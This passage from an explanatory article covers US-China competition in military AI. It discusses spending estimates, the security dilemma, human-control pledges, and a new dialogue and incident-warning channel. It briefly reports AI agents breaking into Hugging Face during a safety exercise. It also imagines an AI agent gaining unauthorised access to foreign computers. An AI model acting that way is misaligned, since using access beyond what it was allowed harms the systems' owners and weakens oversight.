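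The missile story offers some support for this view. American analysts overestimated the Soviet force around 1960, then underestimated its growth later in the decade. Embarrassment about the first error may have contributed to the second.

Suppose that preparing for a stronger China costs an extra $100 billion and that losing a war would cost $5 trillion. The money is worth spending if it lowers the chance of losing by more than two percentage points. Even a fairly small chance that the higher estimates are right could justify the spending.

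But this only works if the money buys protection. China might match the increase, leaving the balance unchanged and both countries poorer. The Pentagon might also spend the money on drones that do not work together, as it did with some of those it bought under Replicator. And a government that fears a strong rival may take risks by rushing weapons into service.

Concern about underestimation is therefore a good reason to improve intelligence, stock more munitions and have factories that can expand quickly, but not to repeat a figure like $4 trillion, because an inflated total doesn't show which weapons the United States lacks.

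### Danger without a race

Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma. He quotes a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, which described the dilemma as one in which many of the ways a state makes itself safer "decrease the security of others". This can happen even if neither side wants a war or spends very much. Scharre acknowledges that competing can also be rational, citing the political scientist Charles Glaser's argument that a state is sometimes better off arming even if its rival will respond.

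The dilemma could make war too fast for people to control. If one army lets machines choose targets in seconds, its rival may feel forced to do the same, even if the machines choose badly. Some Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. Scharre compares this to stock markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators can halt trading for a few minutes, but no one has similar authority to halt a war.

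Fear of falling behind can also lead a military to skip tests. The programme developing the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, was under pressure to keep to its schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous airflow condition. That condition caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The programme skipped these tests even without a race against another country, so rivalry could make such shortcuts more likely.

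Scharre advised governments in 2021 to avoid talk of an AI arms race because it could encourage other countries to cut corners. Hegseth has done the opposite. According to Lawfare, he ordered the military to build AI into various systems and declared that "speed wins". He also told it to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than AI whose goals don't quite match those of its users. Such an order may cost little, so spending figures would not reveal the danger.

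### Would published budgets help?

In Richardson's model, if fear had inflated a country's spending, the country spends less once it sees its rival more accurately. The United Nations has collected military spending reports from its members since the early 1980s, and China takes part. But the standard form has no line for AI, and governments choose what to include. To be useful here, the form would need a common definition of AI spending that separates software from drones and research from purchases.

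More detail can also mislead. A Chinese analyst who took the 2027 request for the DAWG as money spent would greatly overestimate the group's budget, and American commentators made the same mistake with the targets of Chinese guidance funds. A simple improvement would be for both governments to publish what they spent on AI in the previous year. China has little reason to do so, because secrecy may deter an enemy or hide a weakness.

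Publishing the true spending figure would not calm a rival if the figure were high, but it would make it harder to justify a budget with an invented one.

### Limits on uses

Governments can also agree to restrict what AI is used for without limiting spending, which avoids the problem of counting software. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

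Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. He added that this had nothing to do with the two countries' competition in AI, which would continue.

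The understanding appears in none of the written statements released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, with Xi calling for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control.

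Even in Bessent's version, the promise does little to restrict either military. Leaders already decide whether to begin a major operation, and a person could approve one that machines then carry out largely by themselves. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever recommendations the machine produces. Neither government can easily check whether the other keeps the promise, because a drone with a human operator can look exactly like one without.

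The understanding addresses the danger that worries Scharre most, the loss of human control, but it would do little to reduce spending. An army that must keep people in charge of thousands of drones has to pay for more operators, better displays and more reliable communications.

### The U.S.-China talks on AI

In 2024 a large American delegation travelled to Switzerland for the first formal attempt at talks on the dangers of AI. The Chinese side treated the American concerns as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

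Interest revived in 2026, after the American company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because hackers could exploit it. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. After Xi's visit to the United States in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred term for AI. The dialogue was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

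The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The announcement gave no opening date and did not define which incidents would count or what information the countries would share, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report incidents. He suggested that a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* notes that AI agents had recently broken into the American platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise.

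*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The reports from Shenzhen describe a conversation between the leaders, not a formal session of the dialogue. By early December, the public results were an announced channel, a plan to share testing methods and an unwritten understanding about human control.

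None of these limits what either country spends on AI or how many drones it buys. At their Shenzhen summit, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable, but announced no negotiations to reduce weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has long refused such negotiations because its nuclear arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It could make the same objection to a cap on AI spending if it believes it is behind.

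Chris McGuire, a former U.S. National Security Council official, thinks the September agreements may be close to the most that current relations allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives it little reason to accept limits. He still sees value in the talks as a way to build confidence.

The incident channel may be the most useful result for the military. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's computers during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese commanders would have to decide quickly whether the break-in was an accident or the start of an attack. A warning from Washington could help if both governments had agreed in advance who would send it and Beijing had some reason to believe it.
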